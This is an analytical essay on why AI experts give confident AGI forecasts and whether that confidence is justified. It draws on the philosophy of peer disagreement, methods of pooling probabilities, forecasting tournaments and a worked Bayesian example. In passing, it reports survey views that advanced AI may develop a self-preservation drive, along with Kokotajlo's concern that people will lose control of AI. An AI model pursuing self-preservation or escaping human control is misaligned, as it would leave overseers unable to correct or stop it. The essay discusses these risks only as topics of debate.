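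Brooks also points out that exponential trends can stop. From 2003 to 2007 the memory in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. If that had continued, the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because customers stopped needing more once their whole music collection fitted in a pocket. The last error he lists is forgetting how slowly the world replaces its equipment. A self-driving van covered 20 kilometres of German motorway in 1987, but self-driving vehicles were still not in general use thirty years later.

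This list is useful, though Brooks wrote it from experience and didn't test it on forecasters. Most of the errors lead to optimism, and only incidentally to excessive certainty. Several can also make people too pessimistic. Brooks describes how, if a hardware store employee sends us to the wrong aisle, we conclude that he doesn't know the store and ask somebody else next time. A sceptic who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word and decides that it can't be good at mathematics is reasoning the same way. This inference works for people, but it fails for AI because abilities that go together in people don't go together in the same way in AI.

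Moore's Law, the other famous trend Brooks discusses, also shows that his iPod example proves little. In 1965 Gordon Moore extrapolated ten years ahead from four data points, and the trend lasted about fifty years.

Some of Brooks's statements have not held up well. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after one month of classes, and concluded that AI was a long way from improving AI. He was right at the time, but eight years later, by Amodei's account, AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Brooks also called the success of deep learning an isolated event and said that no law predicted when the next one would come. To his credit, he quotes Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and says that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

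### Money and reputation

Company leaders need to persuade investors to pay for data centres and persuade researchers to turn down other jobs, and "we are nearly certain" is more persuasive than "we think it's 60%". People who are less optimistic about AI have such interests too. LeCun's new firm depends on the premise that LLMs are not enough. Marcus has a newsletter and several books whose readers expect criticism of the industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention that public confusion about AI motivated their book. Organisations that warn about the dangers of AGI find it easier to attract donations if AGI seems close.

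Even ordinary academics have a stake in the debate. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, so most professors have little to contribute if scaling is all that matters, but they become central to the field again if new ideas are needed. This may have had some influence on the AAAI survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, though they may equally have doubted scaling for good scientific reasons. Older researchers also remember that funding collapsed after earlier waves of excitement, which gives them a reason to play down a new one.

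Almost everybody has an interest, so pointing one out rarely settles anything. Cases where someone's view conflicts with their interest are more informative. LeCun, for example, was already saying that LLMs would not reach human-level intelligence when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was then spending heavily on them. His own firm came later, so it can't have caused this opinion, although it may now make the opinion harder to give up. Karpathy's ten-year estimate is a weaker example because he had already left OpenAI when he gave it.

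### When a strong opinion has a good reason

Some experts may be confident because they know something that others don't. Staff at the leading companies see models months before the public. Anthropic showed METR evidence about its own acceleration but would not let METR publish it, and Sutskever says he has ideas that he can't discuss. But if inside knowledge were the main reason for their confidence, insiders should largely agree with each other, and LeCun and Wang plainly don't. Inside knowledge also tends to concern the next model or two, so it could justify a confident forecast about next spring, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the method will stall after that.

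The record of short-term predictions partly supports this explanation. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were a little too optimistic, while most other experts underestimated progress. This could be because the leaders knew more, or because they had a bias that happened to make their predictions more accurate. Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code came true first at Anthropic. He apparently knew a lot about his own company and was too quick to assume the same was true elsewhere.

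Other disagreements arise because experts define terms differently, which may partly explain the one between Brockman and LeCun. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, since researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were given the same definition of HLMI and still differed by decades about when to expect it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate several of these mechanisms with a study like Van Zant's. They would collect public statements by, say, fifty prominent AI experts and ask ordinary readers what probability each statement conveys. Then they would privately ask the same experts for a probability, with the definition and deadline fixed, and promise never to reveal who gave which answer. Finally, they would ask the experts for probabilities on a few dozen questions that resolve within a year, and check how often events they call 80% likely happen.

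Suppose an expert sounds 97% certain to readers, says 80% in private, and is right 65% of the time when she says 80%. Then 17 points of her apparent certainty come from how she speaks in public and 15 from overprecision. If she also said 97% in private, she would not be consciously exaggerating, but she might have talked herself into that certainty over the years. It would therefore help to ask younger researchers the same questions in private before any of them become well known, and again later. If those who become famous were already the most confident, the media are selecting for confidence, whereas if they become more confident afterwards, the attention is changing them.

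The study is limited because calibration on questions that resolve within a year may not match calibration on AGI, and nobody has measured the latter.

The informativeness trade-off could be tested by splitting experts into two groups. One group would be asked for a range for AGI, while the other could either give a range or answer "the evidence doesn't support a useful range". If many in the second group chose that answer, and the rest gave wider ranges than the first group, that would indicate that the narrow ranges in interviews mostly reflect a wish to be helpful. Experts who were only overprecise would have no reason to choose the extra option.

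Researchers could test whether experts' interests affect their forecasts by following people who change employers. If someone's forecast moves by ten years in the months after she leaves an AI company and sells her shares, and her former colleagues' forecasts don't change, the job was probably affecting her judgement. But she may also have lost access to unreleased models, which could change her forecast too. The fairest comparison would therefore be with people who lose only the shares or only the access, such as employees who sell all their shares but stay at the company.

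If insiders' forecasts draw on knowledge of a secret model, outsiders' forecasts should move towards those earlier forecasts once the model is public, because outsiders who try it will have much of the same evidence. Companies could make this easy to check by having staff seal their forecasts before a release and publish them a year later.

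## Whether confidence is justified when other experts disagree

Suppose an AI expert with no motive or tendency to exaggerate is 95% sure, after years of study, that current approaches will reach AGI. She then learns that an equally able colleague, who has read the same papers, puts the probability at 20%. Philosophers disagree about whether she is justified in staying at 95%.

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) defines *epistemic peers* as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

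### The case for moving towards a peer

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who split a restaurant bill evenly. One of them calculates in his head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Christensen thinks each should now give the two figures roughly equal credence. Neither should favor his own sum because it feels right. Before they started, both knew that their own reasoning would seem convincing, and both would still have said that either was equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed.

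People who hold this kind of view are called conciliationists. Their central rule is that we must judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on the reasoning in dispute. An enthusiast breaks this rule by saying that LeCun must be missing something because text models will obviously succeed. A sceptic also breaks it by concluding that Brockman can't understand intelligence because he expects it from a text model.

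The rule doesn't require us to take every opinion seriously. If the friend says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, we can keep our own answer. Checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't checked. We can also discount a parent's belief that her child is the best violinist in the school, because we know that parents tend to overrate their children.

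Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. He imagines two equally good judges who watch a long series of horse races without being told the results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident that he is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, he will expect to have been right about 70 times and conclude that he is the better judge, even though he has only compared his opinions with the other judge's. Experts on AGI risk the same mistake because the outcome they disagree about isn't known yet. Someone who has argued with the other camp for ten years may feel that it has been wrong repeatedly, but much of that feeling comes from his own judgment of who won each argument.

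### The case for standing firm

In his earlier paper, Kelly defended what philosophers call a steadfast view. He argued that if I have judged the evidence correctly and you haven't, that is a relevant difference between us, even if we are equally competent in general, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a particular game. He also argued that the number of people who hold a view is often an accident. For example, a tyrant could kill everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute without making the arguments for that side any worse.

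Christensen answers that we always know we could have made a mistake, but a peer's actual disagreement, unlike merely possible disagreement, makes it more likely that we did. If we calculated that each person's share of a restaurant bill was $43, and 17 expert calculators at the table all got $45, it would be irrational to remain just as sure of our answer, even if it happened to be correct.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) gave up part of his earlier position. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues, one at a time. Each independently says the proof fails. Kelly now thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, although she is right.

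Kelly still rejects splitting the difference. Suppose two people have the same evidence, and it supports 20% confidence in a claim. One of them says 20%, while the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. If both must move to 50%, what the evidence supports no longer matters. Kelly thinks a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what peers made of it, so the person who read the evidence correctly should move up from 20%, but by less than the other should move down.

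Kelly also objects that splitting the difference isn't enough to make a belief reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports a claim to 30%, but two colleagues misjudge it, one at 70% and the other at 90%. They compare notes, settle on 80%, and each takes the other's opinion as support. If splitting the difference were enough, their 80% would be reasonable despite the evidence. This mutual reinforcement is a danger inside AI companies, where people with similar training and hopes compare notes every day. Kelly accepts that the agreement of many peers can eventually outweigh the original evidence, but it counts for less if they didn't reach their opinions independently, for example if they all joined a company because they already believed in scaling.

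Kelly's view is more plausible than strict averaging as an account of who is justified, but it is hard to apply. An expert who misread the evidence also thinks she read it correctly, so if both experts try to give extra weight to whoever read it correctly, each will favor herself. The two views also differ less in practice than they seem to, because even the expert who is right has to move some way toward the other's view. Kelly finds it plausible that most of us are too confident about controversial questions in philosophy, politics and history. His view therefore gives little support to someone who is 99% sure about AGI and knows that able colleagues disagree.

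A defender of confidence could say that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one opinion. In Christensen's example, two doctors agree about all the facts of a case but assign a diagnosis probabilities of 65% and 35%, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about how closely a theory fits the data. Similarly, some AI experts give more weight to the long record of improving results, and others to arguments about what a mind needs.

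Perhaps that makes both 60% and 70% reasonable, but it is much harder to believe that 95% and 5% both are, particularly when something depends on the answer. Christensen imagines that the first doctor's diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. The doctor could hardly prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supported his colleague's estimate just as well.

### Whether the rival camps are peers

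If we had to give every thoughtful opponent's view as much weight as our own, we would have almost no convictions about politics, ethics or philosophy. Elga thinks his view avoids this, because people in such disputes rarely regard each other as peers. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about related questions, such as whether people have souls and what role rights play in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

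AI experts can easily say the same about each other. Brockman and LeCun disagree about AGI and about whether learning to predict text gives a model an understanding of the world. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that such disagreements cluster in a survey of 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think we could always switch it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. A second group expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

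Elga's reply explains why experts stay confident, but it seems too generous as a justification. Each camp can dismiss the other as less reliable by citing errors that only its own members recognise, which gives an outsider no more reason to believe either. A better test is whether an expert can point to something both camps accept, such as a record of accurate forecasts or access to data the other side lacks. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends requiring reasons that are independent of the dispute, and argues that some of the difficulties with this requirement also arise for views that demand less compromise.

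By this test, inside knowledge gives some AI experts an advantage on short-term questions. But on whether current approaches will reach AGI, the two camps have little shared record to go on, and neither has a record good enough to dismiss the other. Failed predictions can still count against the person who made them. LeCun's claim about what a "GPT-5000" would never learn is a reason to trust him a little less the next time he says AI will never do something. Even Brockman's opponents can use this evidence, because they can check it.

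The experts may also not be peers because they haven't considered the same arguments. In Field's survey, 63% knew at most the name of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The people least worried about catastrophe knew the least about such ideas, and the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. We can't tell whether knowing the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people seek them out. Either way, an expert whose opponent relies on an argument she has never studied has a reason to study it, and to be less sure until she has.

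Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by the philosopher Jonathan Matheson describes how ordinary disputes differ greatly from tidy two-person cases. Many people take part over long periods, they don't share all their information, and it is hard to tell who is in the better position. Matheson still accepts the sceptical conclusion. That seems right for AI, at least in ruling out near-certainty, because I can't assume I am better placed than the people who disagree with me if I can't tell whether I am.

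The advice that experts should conciliate can undermine itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many able philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it should, by its own rule, become less confident in it. Christensen admitted in an interview with the magazine 3:16 AM that he is probably a bit more confident in conciliationism than conciliationism allows.

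Suppose an expert is 95% confident in a claim, a colleague is 20% confident, and she is unsure how much their disagreement should matter. She thinks it equally likely that she should split the difference, which would put her at 57.5%, and that she should not move at all. If she averages the two recommendations, she ends up at about 76%, well below where she started.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

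In his 1976 paper "Agreeing to Disagree", the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to settle the question. It concerns two people who start with the same prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. Each then receives different information and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If their resulting probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

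The theorem works because a probability carries information. If I know that you started with the same beliefs as I did and reason as I do, I can infer from your different number that you have seen evidence I haven't. I should take that evidence into account even if you never show it to me, and you should do the same with mine.

Kelly explains why Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't settle disputes between peers. Peers have the same evidence, so if they also had the same prior and both followed Bayes' rule, they would reach the same answer without having to talk. If they disagree, at least one of those two assumptions must be false, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

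All of the assumptions look doubtful for AI experts. Sutton and Marcus have different priors, since Sutton starts from the view that general methods usually win in the end and Marcus from the view that a mind needs several kinds of parts. Answers in the AI Impacts surveys shifted by decades with the wording of the question, which suggests that many researchers have no settled probabilities to update. The experts' probabilities can't be common knowledge, because the best-known experts have never stated theirs and listeners suspect some experts of exaggerating. Brockman and LeCun also may not be discussing the same event.

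The theorem therefore doesn't show that AI experts are irrational to disagree, but it does help identify the source of their disagreement. If two experts have seen the same evidence, understand AGI in the same way and reason consistently, their disagreement must come entirely from their priors. An expert who is 95% sure in that situation owes at least part of her confidence to her prior, and she would need some reason to think it was better than her colleague's.

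### One expert at 90% and another at 20%

How far two experts who disagree should revise their estimates also depends on whether they have the same evidence. Suppose both began by giving current approaches a 50% chance of reaching AGI, and one is now at 90% and the other at 20%.

It helps to convert these probabilities into odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The optimist's odds are 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the sceptic's are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. There are several ways to combine the two odds.

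| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (90% + 20%) / 2 | 55% |
| Average the log-odds | √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5 | 60% |
| Treat them as independent evidence | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 | 69% |

If each expert ran her own experiment and the results were independent, 69% is correct. The optimist's result multiplied the odds of the claim by 9 and the sceptic's divided them by 4, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. The two could reach this figure just by telling each other their numbers, as in Aumann's theorem.

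If both experts studied the same experiment, multiplying their odds would count it twice. Suppose both are 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. If they have separate evidence, their combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and both should move up to about 94%. If they read the same report, the second opinion mostly confirms that the first expert read it properly, and both should stay near 80%.

Christensen gives an example in which two people poll different but comparable groups and get conflicting results. Neither has necessarily reasoned badly, since one sample may just be unrepresentative. Each should still move towards the other's conclusion, even if the other's sample was a little smaller.

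AI experts share most of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose an optimist and a sceptic both start from even odds that current approaches will reach AGI, and the optimist ends at odds of 9 (90%) while the sceptic ends at 0.25 (20%). Public benchmark results, which both have seen, triple the odds to 3. The optimist's private evidence, perhaps from an unreleased model, must then have tripled them again, and the sceptic's must have divided them by 12. Counting the benchmarks only once gives combined odds of 3 × 3 / 12, or 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. Treating the two experts' evidence as entirely separate would count the benchmarks twice and give 69%.

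The experts' priors matter just as much. If both had started at 10%, the one who now says 20% would have become more optimistic, as would the one who says about 90%. If their evidence is independent, combining it should give about 95%, higher than either estimate alone. The 20% figure alone doesn't show whether the evidence made that expert more or less optimistic.

When experts have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently, some kind of average makes more sense than multiplying their odds, but the result depends on which average is used. If one expert says 99.9% and another says 50%, averaging the probabilities gives about 75%, while averaging the log-odds gives 97%. The second method gives a lot of influence to the most certain expert, which is useful if she knows more but harmful if she is merely overprecise. Since AI experts share most of their evidence and often show signs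 of overprecision, I would treat 60% as the ceiling for the original pair, rather than the 69% that independent evidence would support.

The plain average of 55% is safer still, because it gives no extra influence to the more certain of the two.

### What happened when forecasters argued

In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI to debate the risk of catastrophe rather than technical progress.

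According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

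Participants who commented on the announcement gave mundane reasons. They had argued in written threads, often with anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by then. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament may have been a poor test of what a good conversation can do.

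The institute's follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), was designed to give participants a better chance of persuading each other. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Together they looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

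Neither group changed its forecast much. The concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best cruxes they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could cause harm and how severe that harm could be.

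Even if both groups had wanted to compromise, they would have had to decide how to average their estimates. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. A government would probably respond differently to those two numbers.

The participants weren't necessarily unreasonable to keep their views. The experts could say that they knew more about AI, and the superforecasters that they had better forecasting records, so each group had a reason to trust itself that didn't depend on the disputed arguments. But each group also knew the other's reason. The XPT's finding that short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk also weakened both groups' case for keeping their views.

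These results apply only partly to disagreements about technical progress. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what goals AI systems will have, whether people can control them, and how governments respond, so two people could agree on the date of AGI and still disagree about the danger. The 22 participants were also recruited because they disagreed, which makes them harder to persuade than most experts. On shorter-term questions in the XPT, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely. We should therefore expect argument to reduce disagreement about next year's capabilities more easily than disagreement about whether current approaches will reach AGI, because the evidence that would settle the AGI question is as far away as the evidence about catastrophe.

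### Why a field needs rival programmes

Some philosophers of science defend conviction on different grounds, arguing that a field may learn more if its members don't all follow the majority, even when the majority is probably right.

Philip Kitcher made this argument in 1990 in "The Division of Cognitive Labor". Suppose, with invented numbers, that exactly one of two approaches can lead to AGI, and everyone gives LLMs a 70% chance of being the right one and LeCun's kind of system 30%. There are 100 research teams, and the right approach will succeed if at least 20 of them work on it. The field has a 70% chance of success if every team works on LLMs, but it is certain to succeed if 20 teams work on the other approach instead.

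This is a good reason for some teams to work on an approach that will probably fail, but they don't have to believe in it. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can motivate them instead. Suppose LLMs have a 70% chance of winning, the other side has a 30% chance, and the teams on the winning side share the credit equally. Each of 80 teams working on LLMs can then expect 0.7/80 of the credit, or about 0.9%, while each of 20 teams on the other side can expect 0.3/20, or 1.5%. An ambitious researcher could therefore join LeCun's side while thinking he is probably wrong.

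Kevin Zollman's computer simulations, published in 2010, give more support to stubbornness. His simulated scientists chose between rival methods and learned from each other's results. If they shared everything quickly, an unlucky run of early results could persuade them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody would gather the evidence to correct the mistake. They could avoid this if information spread more slowly or if they started with extreme beliefs, but if both were true, they could go on disagreeing indefinitely.

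AI may have both problems, since companies keep many of their results secret and several of the field's leaders hold extreme views. The simulations are far too simple to predict how long the dispute will last, but they suggest that although some conviction is good for a field, more isn't always better.

Christensen accepts that people may work harder on an idea they believe in, and that inquiry might go best when researchers are irrationally confident in a variety of pet theories. But he denies that these benefits make their confidence rational. A runner who is sure of winning may train harder, but this doesn't improve her chances enough to justify her certainty.

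### Advocating a view without believing it

Researchers can also defend a theory without being convinced of it. In 2018 Will Fleisher described an attitude he calls *endorsement*, in which a researcher commits to a theory, develops it and argues for it while thinking it fairly unlikely to be true. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright went further in 2021, arguing that the conclusions of scientific papers need not be accurate, justified or even believed by the people who write them. If scientists could publish only what they believed, many useful ideas would never be discussed, because most of the evidence is often against a new theory.

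This is a reasonable defence of strong claims made to colleagues. Other researchers know that a paper is a contribution to an argument, and they can check its reasoning and publish a reply. But the defence doesn't justify telling the public that a question is settled. A barrister can argue for a client she thinks is probably guilty, because the court knows her role and will hear from the other side. If she argued that way as an expert witness, she would be misleading the court. A minister who asks an AI expert whether AGI is coming likewise takes the answer as testimony.

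Even when the public hears both sides, the experts' exaggerations cancel out only if the truth is in the middle. Suppose two experts privately put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80% and 60%, but one says publicly that it is certain and the other that it is impossible. A listener who trusts them equally will settle on 50%, although neither expert believes the chance is that low.

An advocate's mistake also has different consequences in research than in public decisions. If LeCun's firm fails, other teams will still be working on other methods. But a country has only one school system, whether it redesigns its schools for a world with AGI in 2028 or ignores that possibility altogether, so it needs to know the probabilities that experts actually assign.

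A research programme also doesn't need public certainty to survive. Investors back long shots if the reward is large enough, and a student can spend a few years on one if the problems are interesting.

The mathematician Richard Hamming described a better attitude in his 1986 talk "You and Your Research". He said that great scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead with it and doubt it enough to notice its faults. Brockman comes close to this when he calls OpenAI's concentration on text models a bet, since a person who has made a bet watches how it is going.

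## What a more uncertain position looks like

An expert who says only that she isn't sure gives her listeners nothing they can use or check. She can help them without claiming more than she knows by writing down her probability, how she reached it, and what would change it.

### A forecast built from three models

The expert should first say exactly what she is forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as an example of a poor question. A better question is whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record. "Will current approaches lead to AGI?" is about as vague as the first question. She might ask instead whether, by the end of 2030, anyone will sell an AI system that can do 90% of the jobs people now do on a computer, at least as well as a typical worker in each.

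Next she lists the models of AI progress she takes seriously and gives each a weight equal to her probability that it is the right one. For each model, she then estimates how likely the outcome would be if that model were right. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Weight | Chance by the end of 2030 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | 0.40 | 60% | 24% |
| Progress slows | 0.35 | 15% | 5.25% |
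| Breakthroughs are missing | 0.25 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Together | 1.00 | | about 30% |

The table also shows that she should spend most of her time on the weights if she thinks further about her forecast. Doubling the 2% to 4% would raise the forecast by only half a percentage point. Moving a tenth of the total weight from "trends continue" to "breakthroughs are missing" would lower it by nearly six points.

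Finally, she names some evidence that would shift those weights. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, so she might ask whether they will find at least half of them useful if METR repeats the test in 2027. She puts the chance of this at 0.7 if trends continue, 0.3 if progress slows and 0.1 if breakthroughs are missing. If it happens, Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each weight by the matching likelihood:

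0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28

0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105

0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025

These add up to 0.41, which is how likely she thought the result was. Dividing each product by 0.41 gives new weights of about 0.68, 0.26 and 0.06, and her forecast rises to 45%. If the models fail the test again, the same calculation lowers her forecast to 19%. She can publish both numbers before the test, so nobody has to wonder afterwards whether she is explaining away the result.

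The calculation assumes that the test is only evidence about which model is right. If AI that designs good evaluations would also speed up AI research, the 60% should rise too. It also assumes that one of her three models is right, and she may want to keep some weight for possibilities she hasn't thought of.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His early dates reflect the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. His later dates reflect a possible shortage of computing power from about 2028, or poor memory that developers can't work around. He leaves some of the probability for after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He forecasts the spread of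 AGI separately, with a 50% chance that it would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of first existing. Someone can therefore expect AGI soon and mass unemployment late without contradiction.

### Rewriting a "will" statement

An earlier episode of Patel's podcast, with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, opens with a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Read literally, the title rules out AGI in 2040 as firmly as AGI next week. Erdil probably didn't mean that, since his median date for full automation is now 2040. But readers can't tell from the title whether 2040 would have surprised him.

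Here is a version in the form described above. Only the 2040 median is Erdil's.

> Full automation means that machines can do every job as well as people, at no greater cost. I give this a 15% chance by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 80% by the end of 2070. Nearly all of the 15% comes from the possibility that AI will speed up AI research enormously. If a leading company automates its research and progress hardly speeds up, I'll cut the 15% to 5%, but if progress becomes five times faster, I'll raise it to at least 50%.

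A forecast like "probably around 2040, though 2030 or 2070 wouldn't shock me" is short enough for an interview and keeps most of the information in a fuller forecast.

### Published ranges and public bets

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities are similar to the models in the table, but the report doesn't assign them probabilities.

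The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes probability distributions and revises them in public. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for AGI when the scenario came out in April 2025. By November he was estimating around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty, because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. A year later he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. AGI and fully automated AI research aren't identical milestones, but his forecasts have moved in both directions, as we would expect from someone who responds to evidence.

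The odds someone accepts in a bet can also show how confident they are. In the bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage on whether AI will manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus pays $2,000 if it succeeds. Brundage breaks even on average if the chance of success is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so if he cares only about the money, he must be at least that confident. Marcus comes out ahead on average at any probability below 91%. He could sensibly have taken the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed, so we learn almost nothing from it about how sure he is. Both men may also value the publicity more than the money.

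### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he thought they would.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about what some researchers call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power, which produces better AI systems, which find further improvements. If the loop continues for long enough, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil said there wasn't enough evidence to be confident this would happen, and gave it "maybe" a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thinks AI companies are close to automating their own research, and that faster research would then quickly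 remove defects such as AI systems' need for huge amounts of data.

Even in this careful conversation, some of the uncertainty got lost. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill us all within a few years, Kokotajlo clarified that he thinks people will probably lose control unless AI companies slow down substantially, not that we will probably all be dead in a couple of years. In his summary, Patel also says that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. But if full automation of AI research is only slightly more likely than not in 2027, and superintelligence has to come after it, Kokotajlo's probability for superintelligence in 2027 can't be much above one half.

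According to Patel, both men thought that 20% and a little over 50% were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to require a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome may depend on a global treaty.

They could agree on this because the burden of making a plan is small compared with the harm it might prevent. If the burden of preparing is a tenth of the harm it would avert, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so both of them should support it. The gap between their forecasts matters more for measures with a larger burden. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. If a pause were justified only at probabilities above 40%, their forecasts alone would put them on opposite sides, though they could also disagree about whether a pause would work. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive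 can't settle their other disagreement, which is over how kindly future AI systems would treat us and how much we can infer from the fact that current ones mostly seem nice.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Professional forecasters generally want experts to state probabilities. The forum post *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make it possible to see who is consistently accurate about AI and can be used alongside scenario planning.

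Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for most subjects but not for the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is a record of similar cases, such as the records insurers keep on drivers. The second is a physical theory, which astronomers combine with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. The third is judgement, which they think is all anyone has for extinction by AI.

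The judgements also differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero, at least a hundred times lower.

We can't tell from forecasters' track records who overestimates the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show who was better. So someone who gave 1% to every one-in-a-million risk would never be found out this way.

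AI as Normal Technology also makes the political argument that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that reasonable people don't have to accept a forecaster's hunch as that explanation.

These are strong objections to extinction probabilities, but they apply less to forecasts of AGI. AI as Normal Technology's 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, says in its preface that it is generally good to quantify forecasts, and that Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. He and Kapoor are happy for people to forecast milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on them. AGI is harder to forecast than a benchmark score but easier than extinction. Forecasters have trends to extend and some resolved forecasts to learn from, but they have no theory of which abilities come next, and people disagree about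 the definition of AGI.

A forecast can be nearly meaningless because of how the event is defined. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with over 1,300 Metaculus forecasters, who collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed only because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought results on those exams would give governments very little information.

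One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their essay's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make the risk worse. They partly answer this in their footnotes, where they argue that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is defensible, but it concerns who should bear the consequences of a mistake and gives us no reason to think the risk is low.

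Refusing to state a number does not avoid guessing either. A minister who does nothing about a risk is treating it as small, even if she never gives a probability. But numbers make it easy to forget how weak their basis is. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. People are likely to repeat the 10% and leave out the caveat.

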